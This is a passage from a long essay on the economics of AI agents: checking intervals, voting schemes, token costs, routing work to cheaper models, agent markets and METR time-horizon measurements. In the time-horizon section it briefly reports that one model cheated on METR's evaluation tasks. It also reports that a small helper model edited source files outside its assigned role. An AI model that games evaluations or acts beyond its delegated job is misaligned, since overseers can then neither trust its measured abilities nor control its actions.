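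That comparison underrates the agent if someone can check the work partway and save what is good. Suppose the job in the five-step example goes on for thousands of similar steps, and a failure sends the AI back only to the last check. With checks every *n* steps, the human time per step is 6/(*n* × *q*ⁿ) minutes, which is lowest when *n* is about 1/(1 − *q*). At a success rate *q* of 95% per step, the best interval is about 20 steps, and the human time is less than a minute per step. At 99%, the interval rises to about 100 steps, and the human time falls to about 10 seconds.

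The two models are therefore compatible. A task must be long enough to make instructing an agent worthwhile, and beyond a certain length it needs checks along the way. Better models raise that second threshold quickly, since an error rate ten times lower allows about ten times as long between checks. These figures ignore the cost of running the AI, and a firm that pays for every attempt would check sooner.

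### A million steps without an error

A firm can also try to make each step so reliable that a long chain rarely fails. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Language models of the time could solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number grew.

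Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a language model, which received only what it needed for that move. The model returned the move and a description of the new position, which went to the next call. For every move, the system collected answers until one led every other by a set number of votes, *k*. It also threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, because a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. The system made all the moves correctly, using fairly small and cheap models.

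If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right answer with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

If each answer has a 99% chance of being right, a system without voting has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives the system about a one in three chance, and a lead of four gives it about 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The total number of answers therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. With a lead of four, the system needs about four answers per move.

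The voting works only because the pieces are small. If each call had to make 70 moves at 99% reliability per move, its whole answer would be right slightly less than half the time. In the worst case, the wrong answer would then be more likely to win the vote.

Voting also reduces the checking that a chain of steps requires, because it uses the AI's time instead of a person's. The five-step chain with 60% success at each step took 77 minutes of checking. If the winning answer at each step had to lead by five votes, each step would succeed about 88% of the time and checking would fall to about 11 minutes, though each step would need about 19 answers. This is the best argument for Drexler's picture of many small services, since a firm gets long unsupervised runs without giving any component a view of the whole job.

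The puzzle is an unusually good case for this method, however. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the steps in advance, and they describe finding good steps automatically as an open problem. Every move has one correct answer, so a program can count identical votes. Two good letters to an insurer will be worded differently, and the system would need a way to judge whether they are equivalent. A few lines can also describe the position of the disks completely, while a clerk handling an appeal may need to remember a remark from a phone call three weeks earlier. If the models share a misunderstanding, adding votes will confirm it.

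Meyerson and colleagues anticipate the objection that a short program can solve the puzzle. They answer that they wanted to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks, and the puzzle suits that purpose well. But a buyer would want the short program, and a coding agent could write it. An agent that is free to choose its own method can sometimes avoid a million steps, while a system built to carry out a given list of steps cannot.

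### Decisions that only the customer can make

Sometimes an AI goes wrong because it doesn't know what the customer wants, and voting cannot fix that. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides a task into *E* small decisions and supposes that a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI cannot reliably predict what the person would choose. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide the work into suitable pieces. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, total human effort is

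*H* = (ν + *c*ᵥ + *c*꜀ + *c*_d) × *E*

where the three *c* terms are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing the work. Human effort then grows in proportion to the size of the task. In Liang's simulations, where specifying one new decision costs one unit, a task with 30% new decisions takes 0.84 units of human effort per decision. A much more capable agent that can correct most of its own errors reduces this to 0.36, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort.

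Liang admits that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions already make each kind of effort proportional to the task. The interesting part is what happens when they fail. One broad instruction may settle many smaller decisions. An agent might learn a customer's preferences during the job, so that new questions become rarer, and human effort would then grow much more slowly than the task. Automatic tests or proofs can remove most of the checking. Liang combines this last point with novelty to sort tasks into four groups:

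| | A computer can check the result | A person must check the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Few new decisions** | Routine bug fixes: the agent can work alone | Standard reports: the AI writes and a person reviews |
| **Many new decisions** | A new algorithm with tests: the person specifies, the agent corrects itself | Product strategy: the person specifies and reviews |

Liang places frontier research in the hardest group, and expects AI to speed up the use of existing knowledge more than the discovery of new knowledge. The Navier–Stokes proof is a good reason to distinguish new knowledge from decisions that are novel in Liang's sense. The mathematics was new, but the goal fit in a few sentences and a computer could check the result. The agents made a vast number of decisions without asking anyone what to aim for. An extremely difficult job can therefore involve few novel decisions. Planning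 a wedding involves many, even though it is fairly easy.

Liang also seems too pessimistic about reliability when he writes that checks become only slowly less frequent as agents improve. By his own formula, a person who wants each stretch of work to succeed at least 80% of the time must check every 2 steps if the agent is 90% reliable at each step, every 22 steps at 99%, and every 223 steps at 99.9%. The interval grows about tenfold with each improvement, and he assumes that each improvement takes developers about the same effort. For a firm, reducing checks this much matters much more than whether the remaining human effort is still proportional to the size of the task.

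The remaining decisions can pile up on one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share a supervisor who can answer one question at a time. In its example, a coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and another needs to know whether a customer can combine two discounts. Each agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

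An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits for the supervisor's answer. Each failed search makes another one less worthwhile. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there, the first search succeeds 25% of the time. After two failures, the next search has only a 10% chance. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately can always find the best order, because the urgency of a question depends on the others in the queue. Their own method compares agents in pairs, and in simulations it cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules. The method assumes that the system knows the chances of success and that the supervisor's answers are always right.

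This favours some central coordination of agents, but the coordinator could be a simple scheduling program. It needs data on which questions are waiting and what the delays cost, not a broad model of the world.

### Which arrangement suits which work

A drafting tool or assistant suits work with few steps, or work in which people learn what they want by seeing drafts. For example, a doctor's reply to a worried patient is short, and the doctor would have to read it closely anyway. An agent would save a few clicks but would take time to instruct.

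A workflow suits work whose steps are known in advance and recur often enough to justify the design effort. It can run unsupervised for long stretches, and developers can add votes or tests to the weak steps. The clinic's approvals system suits a workflow because nearly every request needs the same information in the same order. The case for an agent gets stronger as exceptions become more common, because designers must either foresee each exception or send it to a person, which interrupts the workflow.

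An agent suits work in which each step depends on what the last one revealed, and the result is easy to check and undo. Fixing a bug is the clearest example, because tests can check much of the result and the firm can discard a bad attempt. These conditions may explain much of the success of coding agents, so the same savings may not appear in work without tests.

The hardest jobs to assign to either agents or specialised tools have many unpredictable steps and no easy check at the end. Raising the clinic's income over a year, which its owner told an agent to do, is one example. The owner will not see the result for a year, cannot rerun the year if it goes badly, and will struggle to tell the agent's contribution from luck. Under the chain model, the owner should divide the job into pieces that somebody can check, such as a week of appeals or a month of unpaid bills, which removes much of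 the need for an agent with a long horizon. Yet the owner has the same trouble judging a human manager and hires one anyway, because nobody can write down all the steps in advance. An agent could get that job without an easy final check if owners came to trust its judgement about as much as a manager's, and if it cost much less.

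## What specialised systems, general models and long-running agents cost

A company that prepares insurance requests for hundreds of clinics can train a model for that one job, or it can rent a general model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay for each use. Renting costs almost nothing to start. Training takes money up front, but a model that does only one thing can be small and therefore cheap to run. The better choice depends mainly on how many requests the company expects to handle and how quickly the rented models get cheaper.

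### When a specialist pays for itself

Suppose that the specialised model costs *F* to build and *s* per task to run, and that the general model costs *g* per task. The specialist saves money once the number of tasks exceeds

*N*\* = *F* / (*g* − *s*)

With invented figures of $200,000 to build the specialised system, $0.02 per request to run it and $0.30 per request for the general model, *N*\* is 200,000/0.28, or about 714,000 requests. A clinic that sends 40 requests a week would take more than 340 years to reach that number, while a company that serves 500 such clinics would take about eight months.

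The $0.30 is a realistic price for one careful answer from a frontier model. Developers charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra, the stronger of the two models, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Reading 20,000 tokens of patient records and writing a 3,500-token answer therefore costs $0.16 plus $0.14, or $0.30.

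Price cuts to general models raise the volume at which a specialist breaks even. In tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra cost $4.00 per task, compared with $6.24 for the version that OpenAI had released in September, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If the insurance request got cheaper in the same proportion, it would cost about $0.19, and the company would need 1.16 million requests to break even instead of 714,000. A company that judged a specialist to be a good investment in September could therefore reach the opposite conclusion by mid-November.

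A specialist has to beat the cheapest general model that can do the job, and the company has cheaper options than Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token, so the same request would cost 7.5 cents and the break-even volume would be 3.6 million. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI aims at repetitive, high-volume work, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Business Today's *OpenAI expands GPT 6 lineup with Sol and Luna models*. That is an eightieth of Astra's price, so the request would cost less than half a cent. The specialist costs $0.02 per request, so it would never pay for itself if Luna does the job well enough.

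Changes in the work also make a specialised system more expensive. If insurers revise their rules every six months and retraining costs $50,000 each time, the company needs about 179,000 requests every half-year just to cover the retraining. With a general model, it could often rewrite the instructions instead.

On the other hand, the specialist may make fewer mistakes. If it avoids one error in every hundred requests, and each error costs $10 to fix, it saves 10 cents per request, which lowers the original break-even volume to about 526,000. The company may also be able to avoid most of the building cost by tuning an existing small model on its past requests. If that cost $5,000 (another invented figure), the specialist would become cheaper than the $0.30 model after about 18,000 requests. Drexler's point about pooled learning favours whichever model handles more of the work, which could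 be either one.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) examines when firms replace employees. It divides the cost of AI in a similar way, but assumes that running costs hardly depend on how capable the system is. That is plainly false at the current prices of Astra and Luna, and the difference in price is why a firm can gain so much by matching the model to the task.

### Why long runs are expensive

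Those figures are for a single answer. An agent works in many steps, and a language model remembers nothing from one step to the next. The software around it therefore has to send the whole record of the job every time, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of everything it has tried. If each step adds *k* tokens to the record, the model reads *k* tokens at the first step and 2*k* at the second. Over *n* steps,

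total input = *k* × *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2

In a long run, twice as many steps means about four times as much reading.

At 2,000 new tokens per step, a run of 100 steps reads 10.1 million tokens, while ten separate runs of 10 steps read 1.1 million in total. At Astra's full input price, the long run costs $80.80 and the ten short ones cost $8.80. Output costs extra, but about the same amount either way.

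In practice, firms pay much less than this because of caching. The developer stores the part of the record that the model has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Astra's cached tokens cost $0.40 per million, and only the 2,000 new tokens at each step cost the full price of $8 per million.

| Input for GPT-6.2 Astra | One run of 100 steps | Ten runs of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 10.1 million | 1.1 million |
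| Cost without caching | $80.80 | $8.80 |
| Cost with caching | $5.56 | $1.96 |

Caching cuts the long run's input cost by 93%, but the long run still costs almost three times as much as the short ones, and the amount of text it reads still grows with the square of the number of steps. In a run of more than about 40 steps, the firm pays more for rereading old text than for new text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same $8 for input but only $0.20 for cached text, which raises that threshold to about 80 steps.

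Caches also expire. An older price list from Anthropic offered storage for five minutes at a 25% surcharge on the stored tokens, or for an hour at twice the ordinary input price. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 has built up a record of 200,000 tokens and asks a manager to approve an email. If the manager answers within five minutes, reading the record for the next step costs 4 cents. If the manager takes longer, it costs $2, assuming the same surcharge still applies. Yang and colleagues found that Perplexity's agent stopped to wait for its user in 38% of sessions, so keeping people involved can add to the token bill as well as the wage bill.

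Splitting the job into ten short runs reduces the number of tokens read, but each run then needs the findings of earlier ones. If each begins with a 5,000-token summary, the ten runs read 1.6 million tokens in total, compared with 10.1 million for a single long run. However, the summary may leave out a detail needed later, say at step 83. Splitting works best when each piece depends on little history, as in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved in more than a million moves. A single agent that kept a record of every move, at 50 tokens each, would have had to read about 27 trillion tokens, which would cost about $11 million even at Astra's cached price.

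### A thousand times the tokens

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the tokens eight models used as coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. Each model attempted every fault four times. On average, the agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a chat about code. The paper's abstract rounds this to 1,000 times. Most of the cost came from input, even with caching. In a closer look at Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached text was the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though cached tokens were the cheapest kind.

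The figure of 1,000 overstates what a buyer would pay to replace a tool with an agent, because repairing a fault in a large program is a much bigger job than answering a question about a short piece of code. *CangjieBench* (2026) is closer to the buyer's comparison because it tests several methods on the same tasks, in a programming language with little training data. A model that wrote its answer directly used about 1,000 tokens per task, while one agent program used about 35,000 and another used between 221,000 and 248,000. The agents were more accurate, but they used less than 3% of their tokens for writing and the rest for reading documentation and their own earlier steps. Agents therefore used between 35 and 250 times as many tokens for the same work, depending largely on the program that ran them.

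Even 250 times as many tokens can be cheap. At GPT-6.2 Sol's full input price, 250,000 tokens cost 50 cents, which is less than a minute of a $45-an-hour employee's time. If an agent gets the job right, it easily earns back the cost of its tokens, so a firm's bigger worry is paying for failed runs.

Bai and colleagues found that token use varied widely when a model attempted the same fault four times. The highest-use run typically took about twice as many tokens as the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates rose a little from the lowest-use run to the next lowest and then levelled off, while the high-use runs repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The models were also poor at stopping when they could not fix a fault. Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on faults that every model failed to fix than on those that every model fixed, though for GPT-5 the difference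 was less than half a million.

These costs are hard to predict. Human experts' estimates of how long a programmer would take to fix each fault were only weakly related to the number of tokens the agents used. The agents' own forecasts were not much better and were consistently too low. However, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap trial can predict the cost of a new task and that careful instructions substantially reduce the cost of some tasks. The models that Bai and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may waste less. Still, the chain model in which AI simply repeats a failed job assumes that repeats are free, which is not true of long jobs.

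Until recently, many customers did not see these costs, because they paid a flat subscription. That worked when people did the typing, since the time they spent reading and in meetings limited how much they used. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* reports that GitHub started moving its Copilot coding assistant to usage-based charges in June 2026, because a short question had been costing the customer about as much as an agent session that ran for hours. Simple code completion stays outside the new charges in paid plans. The new charges give customers a modest reason to choose the simpler product when it will do, which a flat price did not.

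### How much work needs a frontier model

In November 2026 the Wharton School and the consultancy Accenture published an estimate of what agents cost large firms. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton-Accenture Agentic Cost Framework (WAcX)* (2026), it draws on more than 18,000 tasks and activities in 923 occupations, taken from O*NET. Gerut (2026), in *Most work doesn’t need the Ferrari of AI*, describes how the researchers used them. They first considered how much human contact and physical activity each task involved, which left 11,339 tasks that an agent could take on. They then scored each task on five measures of complexity:

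- the number of steps that depend on one another
- any laws, regulations or audits that it has to satisfy
- the number of computer systems involved
- any use of sensitive data
- the amount of data required

In each of 19 industries, only 6% to 11% of the work that agents could do was complex enough to typically need a frontier model. In the life sciences, for example, drafting a patent application scored as complex but enrolling people in programmes did not. The study also estimated that a company with 100,000 employees and 35 agents would spend about $155 million over five years in health care and about $520 million in insurance, with computing among the largest costs in most industries.

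Accenture markets a system for sending tasks to cheaper models. It claims that firms go through a phase in which roughly 95% of their AI use runs on stronger models than the task requires, and that one of its own platforms does this routing at about a sixth of the cost of frontier models. Accenture has a commercial interest in finding overspending, but OpenAI's own results also suggest that a cheaper model can perform nearly as well. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, Sol scored within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

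A more serious weakness is that the researchers scored descriptions of tasks instead of running the tasks on cheap and expensive models to see which needed the expensive one. Some of their measures also seem only loosely related to how capable a model must be. For example, a form that contains patient data needs tighter security, but it is no harder to fill in. The number of steps matters more, and a task with many steps can justify a frontier model even when each step is easy.

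Suppose that a job has 20 steps, and that a cheap model gets each step right 95% of the time and a frontier model 99% (both figures are invented). The cheap model then gets the whole job right 36% of the time and the frontier model 82%. An attempt costs $1.01 with the cheap model and $4.00 with the frontier model, the costs Artificial Analysis measured for Sol and Astra, and a $45-an-hour employee takes six minutes to check each result. If failed attempts are repeated until one is correct, the job costs about $15 with the cheap model and about $10 with the frontier model. If a free automatic test replaces the employee, the job costs $2.80 with the cheap model and $4.90 with the frontier model, so the case for cheap models is strongest where a computer can check the work.

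A model's share of tasks is also a poor guide to its share of spending. If a firm gave 10% of its tasks to Astra and 90% to GPT-6 Luna, and every task used the same number of tokens, the firm would spend only 11% of what it would cost to use Astra for everything. But about 90% of that spending would still go to Astra. That revenue could give developers a strong incentive to keep improving frontier models even if nine in ten tasks never needed one. Complex tasks can also bring very large returns. Eric Bradlow of Wharton, who worked on the study, gave the example of finding promising drug molecules, which could bring a company billions.

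### Small models inside agents

One agent can use both kinds of model. In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) observed that a frontier model working as a coding agent spends much of its effort on easy legwork, such as finding the relevant files and running tests, and that each step adds the cost of re-reading its record. They adapted Anthropic's Claude Code so that the frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave this legwork to a small model running on their own hardware. The frontier model wrote short instructions, and the small model carried them out with a fresh record and returned only a brief report. The frontier model then made the code changes itself.

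They tried two small models, one with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion, which fits on a laptop. On 50 long coding tasks, the results were:

| System | Tasks solved | Frontier model's cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 29 | $2.11 |
| With the 27-billion model | 29 | $0.70 |
| With the 2-billion model | 30 | $0.71 |

Neither small model could have done this work alone. On 30 of the same tasks, the larger solved five and the smaller solved none. Paying market prices for the larger one would have added about 10 cents per task. On 694 search questions, the frontier model answered 663 correctly both with and without help, but help cut its cost to 41% of what it was without.

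The savings grew with the length of the job. On coding tasks that took the frontier model fewer than 25 calls by itself, help from the small model cut the cost to about 60% of what it was without help, though it raised the cost in 11% of these tasks. On tasks of more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter. We would expect this, because what the small model reads never enters the frontier model's record, so the frontier model doesn't re-read it on later calls.

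Small models account for only part of the saving. Claude Code already starts helpers, but runs them on the frontier model. When Gu and Lin kept those helpers and only added a short instruction on what to hand over, the cost fell to 60% of the baseline. They attribute about three-fifths of the saving to the instruction and two-fifths to the small model. Without the instruction, the system with the smallest model solved 22 tasks, seven fewer than the frontier model alone.

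Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a small loss of quality, and the typical long task took 38 minutes with the help instead of 25. The saving also depends on how the frontier model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts and does less legwork of its own, so its cost fell only to 69% of the original. Gu and Lin also cite a study by Samway and colleagues, which found that cheap models are worth using to plan but not to carry out the plan. That is nearly the opposite division of labour, though the teams of models in that study used more computing power to get better results.

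These helpers are cheap and do narrow work, but they are agents, because each one chooses what to search for, which file to open next and when it has found enough to report. The 2-billion-parameter model made about 106 calls per task, and in 9 of the 50 tasks it edited the program's source files, which was supposed to be the frontier model's job. A firm could cut its AI bill by two-thirds this way while running more agents than before.

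The Wharton and Accenture figures need the same care. The researchers started with tasks that agents could take over and then asked how strong a model each one needed, so even the tasks that a cheaper model can handle are ones an agent could do. Expensive models are also used as tools, for example when a clinic uses the most expensive model on the market to draft letters for a clerk to send. Choosing how capable a model to use is separate from choosing whether it acts on its own, and low prices for small models make both tools and agents cheaper.

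Cost pressure seems to limit how much of the work requires a broad view. In Gu and Lin's system, one strong model holds the plan, and the helpers each receive a brief of perhaps 45 words, so they have little use for a picture of the wider world. That looks like the bounded services Drexler described, with an overseer like the one Ngo expected. If it turns out to cost less to use a cheap planner and expensive workers, the strong models will have the narrow jobs.

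### An agent with every tool

Specialists can also do well against a generalist that has access to everything they have. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) set up a small market of AI agents. At each step of a task, the agents whose skills seem relevant enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its own action earns. An agent therefore makes money if it leaves the task in a state that others will pay to take over. Bankrupt agents disappear, and slightly altered copies of rich ones join the market.

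One test used questions about companies' financial filings and four tools, with each agent in the market having only one tool. After 30 practice tasks, the market answered 60% of the questions correctly, up from 45% at the start. A single agent with all four tools also scored 45%. Qi and colleagues then added an agent with every tool to the market, expecting that it might take over. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then shrank back to a single agent. The number of agents specialising in EDGAR, the US database of company filings, grew to between five and eight, as did the number specialising in the web search service Tavily. The generalist's instructions had grown long and vague, while the specialists had learned precise rules about when to act.

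This is better evidence for division of labour than for specialised models, because every agent ran on the same general model and differed only in its instructions and tools. The agents paid rent and bids but no charge for computing power, so the experiment doesn't show which of them was cheaper to run. It was also a single test on a small set of tasks. Still, a company that already rents a general model can create such specialists almost for free by writing different instructions, so the usual break-even calculation hardly applies.

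Drexler could cite this experiment as a case of narrow agents beating a broad one. Carlsmith could reply that the group made and carried out multi-step plans, which meets his definition, even though no single agent planned the entire job and nobody designed the plan.

### Robots, chips and proteins

In robotics, specialised and general systems have until recently seemed far apart. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics 2.5 to turn images and instructions into movements. The model ran a humanoid robot, Apollo 2, on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time at taking metal brackets out of bins and arranging them on trays in the order each car needed. Anthropic reports that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo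 Sim, a simulated robotics test.

The gap between 96% and 64.9% does not measure the value of specialisation. The Mercedes robot did one job in real factories after a few weeks of extra training. Fable 5.2 worked in a simulation, which removes some difficulties, such as worn parts, and may add others. DeepMind's figure is a success rate from a pilot and Anthropic's is a benchmark score, so they may not measure the same thing. Each company also tested its own model. A fair comparison would run both systems in the same robot with the same bins and brackets, and compare their cost per tray, including the time people spend dealing with failures.

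Gemini Robotics is also less specialised than the comparison implies. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and on different robot bodies. In the Mercedes trial, one model reasoned through the overall workflow while another controlled the arms and hands, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). A similar division helped in Anthropic's tests, where general models mostly failed when driving a robot's joints themselves but completed real tasks when supervising an already trained controller. Epoch AI expects general models to increasingly decide what a robot should do and track its progress. The specialised controller would then be a cheap component of a system that plans, as the small models are in coding.

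This division may shift as general models improve. Anthropic's previous version, Fable 5.1, scored only 27.6% on RoboDojo Sim. In some technical fields, a general model has already outperformed a program designed for the job. One task in *Economy of Minds* was to arrange an image-recognition network's calculations on a chip so that they use little energy and time. DOSA, a method built for this problem, scored 80.2 on a measure where lower is better. A general model working as a single agent scored 43.1, and the market of agents scored 39.3.

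Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, shows why some specialised systems are still worth building. DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million of its predictions, which spreads the cost of building it over a huge number of tasks and lets biologists look up most known proteins for free. The break-even formula is most favourable in a case like this, because the laws of chemistry don't change and everyone who needs a prediction can use the same one.

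General models have moved into protein design. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. This does not show that Mythos could replace AlphaFold, because designing a protein is a different task from predicting its shape. Scientists who design proteins often use a shape predictor to discard bad candidates before making any in the laboratory. An agent designing proteins would have good reason to do the same, which would make AlphaFold a tool used by another AI.

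## Whether planning and strategic awareness can be left out of capable models

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on customers wanting models that plan, because the cheapest capable models may be able to plan anyway. How much that matters depends on how models acquire planning and strategic awareness, and on what a developer would lose by keeping them out.

### Knowledge from text, persistence from practice

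The knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Knowing how courts, negotiators and managers behave helps a model predict a judgment, a haggle over price or an email that cancels a project. The persistence comes mostly from the reinforcement learning that follows, which on long tasks rewards a model for splitting up the problem, noticing that an approach has failed and trying another.

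OpenAI's models offer a rough way to separate the effect of later training from that of the knowledge in the base model. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model as GPT-4o, so all three should have started with much the same knowledge. METR estimated that GPT-4o had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about five minutes, compared with about two hours for o3 and three and a half for GPT-5. Later training therefore seems to have increased the length of task the models can complete about 24-fold for o3 and 40-fold for GPT-5. OpenAI probably changed other things too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gain.

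This counts against Carlsmith's suggestion that planning might emerge unintentionally from training on something else, at least for plans that last hours. Developers mostly got that ability by having models practise long tasks, which takes a lot of computing power. A developer that wanted to leave it out could skip that practice and keep nearly all the model's knowledge, but the model would be of little use for work that takes a person more than a few minutes.

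The pace of progress fits this account. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 estimates, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not happened by November, when METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

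Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A developer can easily train a model to persist until a program passes its tests, but the clinic's income agent would need practice at a task that is much harder to score.

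To study what models learn to do first, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, gave a dozen models 150 customer-service tasks at a simulated computer parts shop. One task was to list the customers who had bought a recalled circuit board, which required looking up the product's code and then searching the orders for it. Two weaker models skipped the first step and typed the product's name where the code belonged. The stronger models had largely mastered this kind of planning. When a search for "Vortex Labs" found nothing, one of them tried other searches until it worked around the database's spelling, "VortexLabs".

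Even so, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. The stronger models' failures were mostly lapses of attention or common sense. For example, GPT-5 read a message from a parent whose son had bought something without permission, but did not work out that the parcel had already arrived and the parent was therefore asking for a return. The failure rate is weak evidence about current models, because the tested models date from 2025 and Surge AI, which ran the study, sells such simulated workplaces. The more interesting result is that the models learned to plan before they could reliably tell what a customer meant.

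### How long a task models can finish

METR's horizon has become the standard measure of this kind of persistence. METR gives AI agents software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can score, and hires professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the same tasks. Each agent makes six attempts per task. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time *t* rises:

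*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, the agent completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard tasks are, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

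METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its time horizon is therefore a reasonable measure of agentic planning.

Time horizons have grown quickly, though the estimates have become less certain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long.

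| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours | Depends on whether cheating counts as failure or success |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Human times are mostly estimates |

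METR does not regard any of the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because only five of the 228 took people that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more. METR (2026) also found a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and correcting it lowered them by up to 20%.

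ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. Counting people's failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The trend over a year or two is more reliable than the horizon of any one model.

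*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. METR called the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

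### The same models at work

Agents have much shorter time horizons on work that employees hand over to them than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. That puts their 50% horizon at roughly two hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

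METR would expect some of this gap. Its tasks come with complete instructions, and it compares its human times to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project. Staff who have worked on a system for years do the same job faster, so by their times it counts as a shorter task. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder jobs as the models improved. Naam is right that a week-long horizon doesn't equal a week of a researcher's job, but his figures of nine and 16 minutes understate what the agents can do.

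If an agent failed at a steady rate per minute and succeeded on 80% of 16-minute tasks, it would succeed on about 8% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46%, so length explains only part of the failures. The kind of work explains a lot of the rest. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A buyer would therefore gain more from learning which jobs an agent can do than from shortening every job.

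### What models know about their own situation

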